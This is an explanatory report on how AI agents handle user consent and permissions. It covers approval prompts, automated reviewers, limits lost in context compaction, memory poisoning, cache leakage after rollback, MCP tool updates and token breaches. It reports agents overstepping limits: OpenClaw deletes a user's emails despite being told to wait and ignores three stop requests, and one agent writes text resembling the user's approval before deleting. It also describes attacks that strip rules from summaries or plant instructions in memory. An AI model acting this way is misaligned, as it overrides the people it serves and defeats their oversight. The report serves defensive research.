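The wording of the approval prompt probably matters more. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easy to understand, but even a professional may not be able to tell what a command will do. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this, since people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained more.

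Technical experience did not protect the testers. Wu and colleagues also found that people who knew and used AI more were more willing to share data, so familiarity may make users less cautious. An expert may still do better than a beginner when both see the same command, and neither finding rules this out.

In Yan's study, approval varied widely with the type of action. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about their travels. People seem better at refusing a visible intrusion on their privacy than at spotting technical danger. The two studies differed in all these respects at once, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed.

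### When a model's guess replaces consent

Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who emails an agent to ask for details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and neither a general rule nor a second model can reliably distinguish the two. The user would probably know at once, so the agent should ask her, stating clearly who is asking and what they want.

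A written rule is better for a decision that Ruth can make completely in advance, such as never sending anything from her tax folder. She makes it once, when she is not in a hurry, and a persuasive email can't change it later. Yan's results don't count against such rules, because only 16 of the 140 rules in that study were "never" rules.

A second model is most useful for catching dangers that nobody thought to list. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The second model blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request. A tired person might well have approved it after seeing a mention of billing access, and few people would have written a rule for this case beforehand.

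The objection to letting that model approve actions is that it replaces the user's consent with a guess. It can estimate what Ruth would accept, but she has not agreed to the action and may never learn that anyone made a decision. Anthropic's finding that the reviewer's misses mostly came from misreading consent gives the objection more force. So do the views of Li and colleagues' participants. Fourteen of the 16 would use auto mode only when little was at stake, and when they imagined auto mode approving an action that ConLeash wanted to check with them, all 16 sided with ConLeash. (They were taking part in a study by ConLeash's developers, which may have influenced their answers.)

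A defender of automatic review can answer that a click on an unread prompt is hardly better evidence of consent. Ruth can also knowingly leave small decisions to a reviewer, as she might to a human assistant. This is a good argument if she chose the reviewer, knows what it may approve, and can see what it did approve. It does not apply to the "Needs approval" setting, which told users they would be asked. It is also harder to make when the reviewer is on by default. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, so many people will have a reviewer they did not choose.

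The objection is much weaker against a reviewer that only refuses actions or refers them to the user. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that resembled a prompt injection, it refused on safety grounds. Such a refusal is irritating, but the user can still send the email by hand, while a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. It therefore makes sense to let a model approve actions that the user can easily undo, and to require the user's approval for payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

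## Do a user's limits survive summaries and stored memories?

A limit a user types into a conversation, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm", is more fragile than a rule in a settings page. It exists only as text, so it restrains the agent only while the model can still read it. The harness can drop the limit when it summarises a long conversation (compaction) or copies parts of it into memory, even though the task continues.

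*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a standing instruction a side constraint. Removing it leaves the task's goal unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to reply to the plumber and, from now on, to show her every draft before sending it. Replying to the plumber is the goal, and showing her drafts is the side constraint, which also covers later emails.

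### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents.

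In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, she wrote, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop in three messages over the next three minutes. The agent kept going and added a comment to its commands about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to intervene physically to stop it.

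Her explanation may be incomplete. Another user suggested that leftover instructions to "be proactive" caused the problem. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

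### What a summary leaves out

Compaction usually works like this:

1. After each turn, the harness measures the length of the conversation, ℓ(H). It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where L is the size of the context window and α is a fraction. The fraction is usually 0.90 to 0.95, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. The harness sends the conversation to a model, often the one already doing the task, and requests a summary.
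3. The model writes the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals.
4. The harness starts a fresh context with the summary and a request to continue.

A summary can include everything an agent needs to continue working and still leave out a limit the user set, as in "The user is clearing out old newsletters; 240 of 460 emails reviewed; continue from number 241." A summary can also change the goal. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

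Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and leaves out the rules because they are needed only to continue it correctly. The wording of some summary requests fits this hypothesis. One from Anthropic's documentation calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Asking for the limits explicitly doesn't reliably preserve them. OpenClaw's summary request has a heading for constraints and preferences, and the request that Salle and colleagues used also mentioned constraints that should persist, but both still produced summaries without them.

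Whether a limit survives also depends on its position in the conversation. Users tend to state limits at the start, furthest from the request for a summary. In one of Wang and colleagues' configurations, 36% of constraints survived when they came at the beginning of the history, 57% in the middle, and 80% at the end.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and OpenClaw's summary request. The inbox held 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until instructed. After compaction, a scripted user said "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

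| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the limit restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unauthorised deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the limit, but in only two of the 25 where the summary kept it.

The sample is smaller than it looks because Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction, then continued each one with five different phrases. The zero in the first column comes from 20 separate runs, and only five of the 20 summaries kept the limit. The direction of the result is clear, but the exact rates could be very different for another model or inbox.

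Restating the limit cut the deletions by more than half but didn't end them. In one failure, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The experiment had no other safeguard to prevent these deletions. Restoring a lost instruction solves only part of the problem, because the model can still disobey an instruction it has just read.

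### Retention and obedience

The researchers then tested 15 side constraints in long histories from three kinds of work: chatting, using tools and online research. A model judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human on all 50 examples they both checked. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints, but the average hides a wide range:

| How the harness shortened the history | Tool use | Research | Chat |
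|---|---|---|---|
| Kept only the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did far better on two of the three, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The chat histories are the least realistic, because Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations to make each one. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer in force. But constraints were also lost without this artificial set-up. The researchers collected 126 constraints that developers had written in real requests for software changes, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

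Whether a constraint appears in the summary is only half the question, since what matters to the user is what the agent does next. Wang and colleagues gave models a choice between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it. A model that has never seen the constraint will still choose correctly about half the time, so they defined a measure that removes this head start:

effective retention = (compacted − no constraint) / (upper bound − no constraint)

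Each term is a rate of correct choices. "Compacted" is the rate when the model reads a summary of a history that included the constraint. "No constraint" is the rate when it reads the full history without the constraint, and "upper bound" is the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary. With hypothetical rates of 60%, 50% and 90%, effective retention is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. The summary preserved only a quarter of the constraint's possible effect, even though the model chose correctly 60% of the time. A score of 1 would mean the summary preserved all of that effect, and 0 would mean it preserved none.

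Wang and colleagues' best result for gpt-oss-120b was about 0.28, on tool use. In a smaller test where the model could write freely and call tools, it complied 31.8% of the time after compaction, 73.4% with the full history, and 99.7% when the constraint came after the summary. A larger context window would therefore help, but long histories weaken a limit even when nobody shortens them.

### Keeping limits on a separate list

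Users can improve the chances that a limit survives by marking it as important or repeating it. The benefit of repetition levels off after about 30 mentions, though few people would repeat a limit that often. Wang and colleagues' remedy uses a separate small model, so that keeping the limit doesn't depend on the user or the summariser. The model reads each message from the user and adds any instruction meant to last to a list. When the harness compacts the conversation, it attaches the list to the summary.

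The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of constraints, depending on the kind of work, and models then chose correctly at least 93.4% of the time. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Adding a sentence to the summary request that asked for every lasting constraint helped much less. On chat histories, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

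The extractor did worst on limits to what the agent may do. It missed about 12% of them, and these are the limits that prevent deletions. It also adds limits to the list but never removes them. If Ruth says "wait for my go-ahead" and later gives it, the limit stays on the list, and the model has to work out from the rest of the conversation that she has lifted it.

### Workplace rules

An employer's rules for an agent can be lost in the same way. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine tasks, each with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent received the rule, worked through a long series of harmless steps, and then got a request that would break it. Fixed code checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address, so the main result did not depend on another model's judgment. The experiment had 1,323 episodes,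 27 for each model in each condition.

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Rule given, then compaction | 30% |
| Rule inserted again after compaction | 0% |

The averages combine models with very different results. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4%, and GLM-5.1 in none.

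Chen's evidence that the missing text caused the violations is strong. In an analysis of five models, agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes when the summary included it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 when the summary left it out. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Agents broke the rule 7 to 13% of the time when working from GLM-5.1's summaries, while GLM-5.1 broke it 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's. A company that chooses a careful model for its agent may lose the benefit if a different model writes the summaries.

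Compaction increased violations most for rules that no model could have learned in training. Violations of workplace rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for rules against dangerous acts that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A user's personal limits are like the workplace rules, because a model can't learn in training that Ruth wants to see her drafts.

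Chen deliberately asked for very short summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary products. As the word limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Real use can also lead to more violations than a single compaction does. Violations reached 78% after four rounds, and one widely available summarising component led to violations in 95% of runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM-5.1, though with only 20 runs each.

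Chen also tested deliberate attacks. An attacker who writes text the agent reads, such as a document, can make the summary more likely to leave out a rule. This resembles prompt injection, but the attacker removes a legitimate instruction instead of adding a false one. Models that kept the rule through ordinary compaction sometimes lost it under attack. When Chen searched for more effective attacks on three models, violation rates reached between 65% and 100%.

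Chen's remedy, called pinning, has the harness store the rule separately and insert it word for word after each compaction. This adds about 47 tokens, and in the main experiment it stopped all violations, with and without attacks. It didn't make the agents overcautious, and they completed 99% of permitted actions. Pinning failed when a forged message in the recent conversation claimed that the operator had withdrawn the rule. Agents accepted the claim 17% of the time, and still 10% of the time when the pinned rule included a warning that messages could not override it. Pinning also needs a rule that can be quoted. Wang and colleagues' extractor could supply one from a user's messages, but neither method would capture a limit that Ruth only implied.

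### Good scores, missing rules

Compaction looks much less harmful in the October study by Salle and colleagues. They had leading models from early 2026 reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small language models, and varied how soon the harness compacted the conversation. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored only 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction started at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later.

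In the same runs, the summaries left out many of the agents' rules. In the program-rebuilding task, agents had three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule omitted once can't return. The losses also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

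Scores can stay steady because most of the information these tasks require is in files. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can check the code. But the code does not contain the instruction to stay off the internet, and an agent that has lost a rule has no sign that anything is missing. This may be why scores did not improve when the whole conversation was saved to a file where the agent could have looked up the rules.

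To see what happens with real users, Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions containing 269 instructions from before a compaction:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped requests for features. Someone who judged the agent by its finished program would probably miss this, since the features would all be there.

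Overall, these summaries kept 81% of instructions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Part of the reason is that more than a third of the 269 instructions were requests for features, not side constraints. About 64% of the two kinds closest to side constraints survived. The sessions also came from people using a commercial coding agent on their own projects, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models on histories they had assembled. Better models probably lose fewer limits, but losing about one in three is still a poor record for instructions like "don't touch the payments code".

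Neither figure measures how often harm occurs, because an agent that has lost a limit may never have occasion to break it. Salle and colleagues did see agents cheat, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started. The inbox experiment and Chen's tests give stronger evidence that lost limits lead to forbidden actions, because the researchers made sure the agents had occasion to break the limits.

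### When a suggestion becomes a fact

Memories that outlast a session raise a different problem, because a claim can be stored without its source. Suppose an email from the plumber's firm says that Ruth prefers to pay deposits by bank transfer, though she has never said so. If the harness stores only that preference, nothing in a later session will show that it came from someone who wants her money.

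Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They write Π(ℓ) for the set of uses that a claim's source permits, and Π̂(m) for the uses that the stored memory m appears to permit. Authority collapses when writing the memory erases the distinctions needed to prevent this:

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ)

The memory's wording seems to allow something that its source does not. This can happen even if the claim is true and nobody intended any harm. A calendar tool can correctly show that Friday is free, but that doesn't mean Ruth has decided to book it.

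The study used 350 pairs of constructed conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, such as the name of their home city. In the other, the same claim comes from the agent or a tool's output, and the user never confirms it. Everything else is the same, including a later request that the agent can carry out only by using the claim.

A separate model, which was not told which system had written the memories, classified each unconfirmed claim as missing from memory, stored with its source or uncertainty intact, or stored as plain fact. When the experiment went on to test the agent's actions, fixed code compared the agent's tool call with the forbidden one, including every detail of the input.

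Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from popular memory systems, on each of seven models. Authority collapsed at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, at rates from under 3% to 44%. The remaining combination avoided it only because it stored none of the 350 unconfirmed claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, stored 17.8% as plain fact, and stored 8.2% with the source intact. Most of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving claims out. About two-thirds of the unconfirmed claims that the systems stored lost their source.

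To measure the consequences, the researchers gave agents the memories directly. When the memories didn't record the source of a claim, agents acted on it about equally often whether or not the user had made it, taking the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4%. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%.

Adding an authority label to each memory helped much more. The label is a separate field that records whether the user authorised the claim. With correct labels, forbidden actions fell to 5.8%, while permitted ones rose slightly to 53.9%. The label only works if the model follows it, and GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of labelled cases.

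A real system has to work out the labels itself. In a complete test, a model identified the message that each memory came from, and fixed code assigned the label based on who wrote it. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, and success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. The starting rate was low partly because the system had stored only 139 of the 350 unconfirmed claims, and it acted on 42.4% of the ones it stored. The true rate with labels could still be several per cent, because all 350 cases derive from just 50 original conversations. Labels also can't restore information that the system never stored, which is one reason the agent still failed most of the permitted tasks.

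### Planted and outdated memories

An attacker can exploit stored memories through memory poisoning, in which text from an outside source causes the agent to save an instruction that affects later sessions. The instruction may take effect weeks after Ruth closed the harmful document, when nothing she types looks suspicious.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and Claude Code. The attacker had no access to the agent and could only publish a document. The user then gave the agent that document and asked an unrelated question about it.

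| | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the planted instruction | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Planted instruction caused a leak in a later session | 55.5% | 81.7% |

The agents usually answered the user's question correctly, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. They saved the instruction more than 90% of the time when it arrived as plain text, but about half the time when it arrived in an image. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because images pass through an extra tool, which makes the agent more likely to treat the contents as untrusted.

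These rates don't describe the products as most people use them. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so Claude Code was not using Anthropic's models, and the email, calendar and documents were simulated. A warning in the agent's instructions often reduced how many planted instructions it saved, but gave little protection once a planted instruction was in memory. It is therefore best to check a memory when the agent writes it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that this is harder for email and web tasks than for code. A coding agent can run tests before it saves a lesson, although passing them does not prove that the lesson came from a trusted source.

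A memory can also mislead without an attack, because it is out of date. Suppose Ruth's accountant moves to a new firm, and the assistant's memory holds both the old address and the new one. Both are relevant to "send this to my accountant", so a search may return either. *TEPA* (2026) argues that memory should track whether an entry is still valid as well as whether it is relevant. Its method removes a contradicted entry from the active memory before any search and keeps a copy for later inspection. According to Shah and Kathrotia's summary, the same study found that once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory.

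This works when two entries are clearly about the same thing, such as one person's address. It helps less when the agent has to combine several facts, a problem *TEPA* leaves to better retrieval methods. Limits often have to be combined in this way. If Ruth tells her assistant to send routine invoices without asking, and later says she wants to approve anything over £500, the second instruction only narrows the first. Deleting the earlier memory would lose a permission she still wants to give, and keeping it unchanged would let a £2,000 invoice through.

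### Cancelled text that stays in the cache

Sometimes the aim is to make the agent forget something. If Ruth rejects a step prompted by a suspicious document, the harness can roll the conversation back to before the agent read the document. The document is then gone from the transcript, but the server that runs the model may still hold traces of it.

A model produces each new token using numbers it calculated from all the earlier tokens. Servers often keep these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. If the harness deletes the rejected turns from the transcript but continues the same session on the server, the model still uses numbers calculated from the deleted text.

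*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect on seven open-weight models. In each test, a rejected part of the conversation named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive file. The application cancelled that part and asked the agent to finish the delivery. The researchers sent an identical final request with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, so only the cache could explain a difference.

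The attacker's address was nowhere in the request, but the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In all 63 cases, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the conversation, so the rollback didn't change the agent's choice. The file still went to the attacker in 7 of the 21 cases where the deleted text only stated a recipient and contained no command.

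The 25 cases came from four of the models. Two of those four models failed every test, while three other models, including the largest, never failed. The researchers chose the 63 combinations, and each one always gives the same result, so the proportion does not predict how often real systems would fail.

The fault also depends on how the server stores its cache. It arises when an application keeps a session open and reuses that session's cache after a rollback. Many servers instead look up cached work by matching the text of the new request. Deleted text is not in the request, so those servers never reuse the work cached for it. Zhang and Yang record the risk as unknown for commercial services that hide their caches.

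A developer who controls the server can fix this with little effort by rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript, cutting it back to the point of the rollback, or restoring a copy saved earlier. Each of these methods stopped every failure in Zhang and Yang's tests, while telling the model to distrust rejected content did not eliminate the failures. Shah and Kathrotia add that a complete rollback also has to undo any memories the agent wrote during the cancelled steps. Otherwise, Ruth could reject the document and get a clean transcript and cache, only for the document's contents to reappear the next time the assistant loads its notes.

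## When does an old permission stop matching what was agreed?

An agent can keep a record of everything its user said and still act on a permission that no longer matches what the user agreed to. This can happen when the tool, the company running it or the user's reasons for granting access change but the wording of the permission stays the same.

### One grant over a year

Suppose Ruth approves an email assistant in March to handle her invoices. Her approval lets it read and send mail, and she never changes those permissions.

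| Month | What stays the same | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| May | The sending tool keeps its name | An update adds an optional field for blind copies |
| June | The assistant may read and send mail | Ruth uses it to plan a holiday, so it now writes to strangers |
| August | "Read mail" covers the whole mailbox | The mailbox now holds letters from her doctor |
| September | The mail tool's server keeps its name | The operator has moved it to another host |
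| November | The assistant keeps its name and token | The developer has replaced the model |
| January | The assistant's access still works | Ruth has stopped using the assistant |
| February | The assistant's access still works | Ruth has changed her email password |

Changing a password does not remove an app's grant, as Wes (2026) points out in *The OAuth Prompt Is Becoming the New Diplomatic Pouch*, an article about an FBI warning on malicious apps. Ruth's new password may therefore not shut the assistant out, even if she expects it to. A provider can choose to cancel grants when a password changes, but Ruth should check her list of connected apps.

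Nobody is well placed to notice all of these changes. The assistant's software could detect the new field in May, and the mail provider could see in January that the assistant had become inactive, but only Ruth knows that she approved it for invoices.

### How an approved tool changes

MCP clients fetch tool definitions while running, so developers can update a tool without asking every user to reinstall it. The definition the model reads today may therefore differ from the one the user approved.

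In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual standard. But a user who had written a rule about commands with one shell in mind could no longer rely on it, because another shell may interpret the same text differently.

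A provider might maliciously change a tool after users approve it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, while keeping the same name and version number. Clients miss such changes when they tie approval to a tool's name and don't recheck its definition.

At the end of September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products, including developer kits, applications and a scanner. Six did not ask for new approval when an approved tool started accepting more inputs, and the researchers could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. The code editor VS Code, for example, derives a tool's identifier from its name, so the approval survives the change. The scanner compared only the tool's description, so it gave no warning when the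 inputs changed.

### How often tools change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, a directory of servers, as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may have been harmless corrections.

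Moving to a different host is more worrying, and 370 servers (4.2%) did so under the same name. Kraishan believes most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry looks more stable in Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed it for 89 days. About three-quarters of entries never changed, and only 11.9% changed within 30 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's 51.1%, which leaves out servers with a single version and covers up to eleven months. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes Bharti recorded.

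Neither study shows what happened to the tools themselves, because the registry does not record their definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did compare tools and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original ones and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Only some changes to a tool give it more power. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 server packages and found 1,197 changes to the inputs of existing tools. Of the 580 that kept every old call valid, 412 also allowed something new. At least 76 of these gave the agent more control over what it acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. This is evidence that updates to widely used servers can give agents more control, but not of how often this happens, because the sample was not random and a few packages accounted for most of the cases. One server for automating phones added file-path fields to 37 tools.

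### Asking again when a definition changes

A client can detect a changed definition by fingerprinting it:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a cryptographic hash of its definition, a short value that will almost certainly differ if anything in the text does.
2. Whenever the server sends its list of tools, the client computes the hash again.
3. If the values differ, the client suspends the tool and asks the user about the change.

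This catches every change to the definition, including corrected spelling, so it produces many unnecessary prompts. Browsers use a narrower test, and disable an extension when an update adds a permission. Ameur and colleagues apply the same idea to tools. Let [S] be all the inputs that the old definition accepts, and [S′] all those that the new one accepts. Programmers call an update compatible when every old input still works:

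[S] ⊆ [S′]

To preserve a permission, the inclusion has to run the other way, so that the update allows nothing new:

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Here K is the set of fields that could carry authority, such as a recipient or a file path, and π_K picks out the combinations of values those fields can take. The Desktop Commander update passes the first test but fails the second, because the shell field was always absent before and can now contain any text. By default, the method puts every field in K, so a server cannot avoid the check by giving a dangerous field a harmless name.

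Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have asked for new approval of an existing tool:

| The client asks again when | Prompts | Compatible updates that allowed something new and ran without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The accepted inputs change | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The update might allow something new | 645 | 0 |

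The last rule requires only 28 more prompts than the compatibility rule, and it catches all 412 updates that the compatibility rule misses. Its 645 prompts come from 39 packages over 21 months, so someone with ten such servers would answer about eight a month on average. The true number would be higher for servers that publish often, since the researchers sampled at most 20 releases per package, and every rule also requires prompts for newly added tools.

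Ameur and colleagues warn that 645 questions could still lead people to approve without reading, and they did not measure how many of the questions users would find unnecessary. But eight prompts a month is a small burden compared with the dozens a coding agent can produce in one session. The prompt should describe the new power in plain words, such as "This tool can now send a blind copy to another address."

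Kraishan also recommends asking for permission again when a server moves to a different host. There were only 441 such moves in 37,160 updates, so this would add few prompts.

### Changes behind the same definition

A fingerprint of a tool's definition cannot detect a change in the code that runs when the tool is called. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers stayed the same. This does not show that any of the changes were harmful, but fingerprints of the tools' definitions would not have revealed them either.

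The researchers propose recording a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs, then repeating a random selection of the tests before using the tool. In an experiment where other tools had replaced the trusted ones, this cut the number of tasks affected by wrong data from 15 of 16 to 9. Two replacement tools always passed because none of the test inputs triggered their changed behaviour. The method would also miss a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere. It is awkward for tools that act on the world, since testing an email tool may mean sending an email.

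### The Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release a new version of the command-line program for Cline, a coding assistant. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only differences from the previous release were the version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the assistant involved in the deleted inbox case. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

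Cline said the release contained no malicious code and nobody had accessed user data. The harm was therefore small, but people who had chosen one agent also got a second without agreeing to it. The main program's fingerprint would still have matched, so detecting the change would have required checking the whole package, including its installation instructions.

The release was possible because Cline had failed to revoke the token. A researcher had privately reported the underlying weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Staff then deleted the wrong token. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. Someone used that token eight days later.

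Cline now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working. It has also stopped using long-lived tokens to publish the program, and each release comes with signed evidence of the code and build process that produced it. That evidence helps expose a release by an outsider, but it would not warn users about an unwelcome change that Cline approved.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored the tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy records from many of these companies. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers had also taken refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens would have given little protection.

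The customers' permissions had not changed, but someone else was now using them. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers saw an approved app in Salesforce, but the tokens were in the cloud systems of Salesloft, Drift's owner. A break-in at Salesloft therefore gave access to its customers' records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers also used Drift's tokens to access mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

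SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security company, one of the breach's victims, as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. A token still connected Drift to its Salesforce records, and SpyCloud cut the connection only after learning of the breach. Ruth is in the same position in January, when she has stopped using her assistant but has not withdrawn its access.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the attack on its records. The attackers got in on 12 August, explored for several days, and copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn until 23 August that the breach affected it. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. Revoking Drift's access could not protect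 those tokens, so Cloudflare had to replace them too.

### Withdrawing a permission

Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, which is little help when an agent works for days in one session. Two other systems learn from a user's decisions but provide no way to undo what they have learned.

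Commercial agents generally did better, but when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in late May and early June 2026, they found no way to withdraw its access to a folder within the app once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. To remove the access, the user had to use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall the app. The finding applies to the version they tested, and such products change quickly.

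A company can disable an account or revoke a token and still leave an attacker with working access elsewhere, because a chain of systems, often with different owners, accepts the same authority. Wes (2026) describes this problem in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, which discusses guidance that NIST published in September 2026. Ruth's assistant may have passed some of its access to helper agents, so she needs confirmation that their access has ended too.

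### When the developer replaces the model

When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may choose differently among the actions the user has permitted, even if the tools accept the same inputs as before. In that case, the fingerprints match and the test in *SchemaCaps* finds nothing new. The models in the *Governance Decay* experiments, for example, differed widely in how often they broke workplace rules after compaction.

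There is a good case for letting the permission carry over. Ruth approved an assistant and probably never chose its model. If she learned from a prompt only that the assistant now used a newer version, she couldn't judge whether to continue. Keeping the old model could also be riskier, since newer ones often resist prompt injection better.

However, some of Ruth's permissions may rest on how the old model behaved. Suppose she let the assistant reply to clients without asking her because its first 50 drafts were good. Those drafts are weaker evidence about the new model. An employer who replaces a bookkeeper might give the replacement the same access to the accounts, but would probably check the first few payments.

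It therefore makes sense to treat Ruth's permissions differently depending on why she granted them. Her limits should always carry over, and so should access that she would grant to any competent assistant. Permission to take hard-to-reverse actions without asking should be suspended until the new model has proved reliable. The developer should also test whether the new model follows the kinds of limits users have set, because Ruth cannot do this herself.

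Developers sometimes build an agent on a model that another company runs, and that company might replace the model without telling them. Chen and colleagues mention Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of a service's output to check whether it still runs a trusted model. The test could reveal a replacement, but not whether the new model will respect Ruth's limits.

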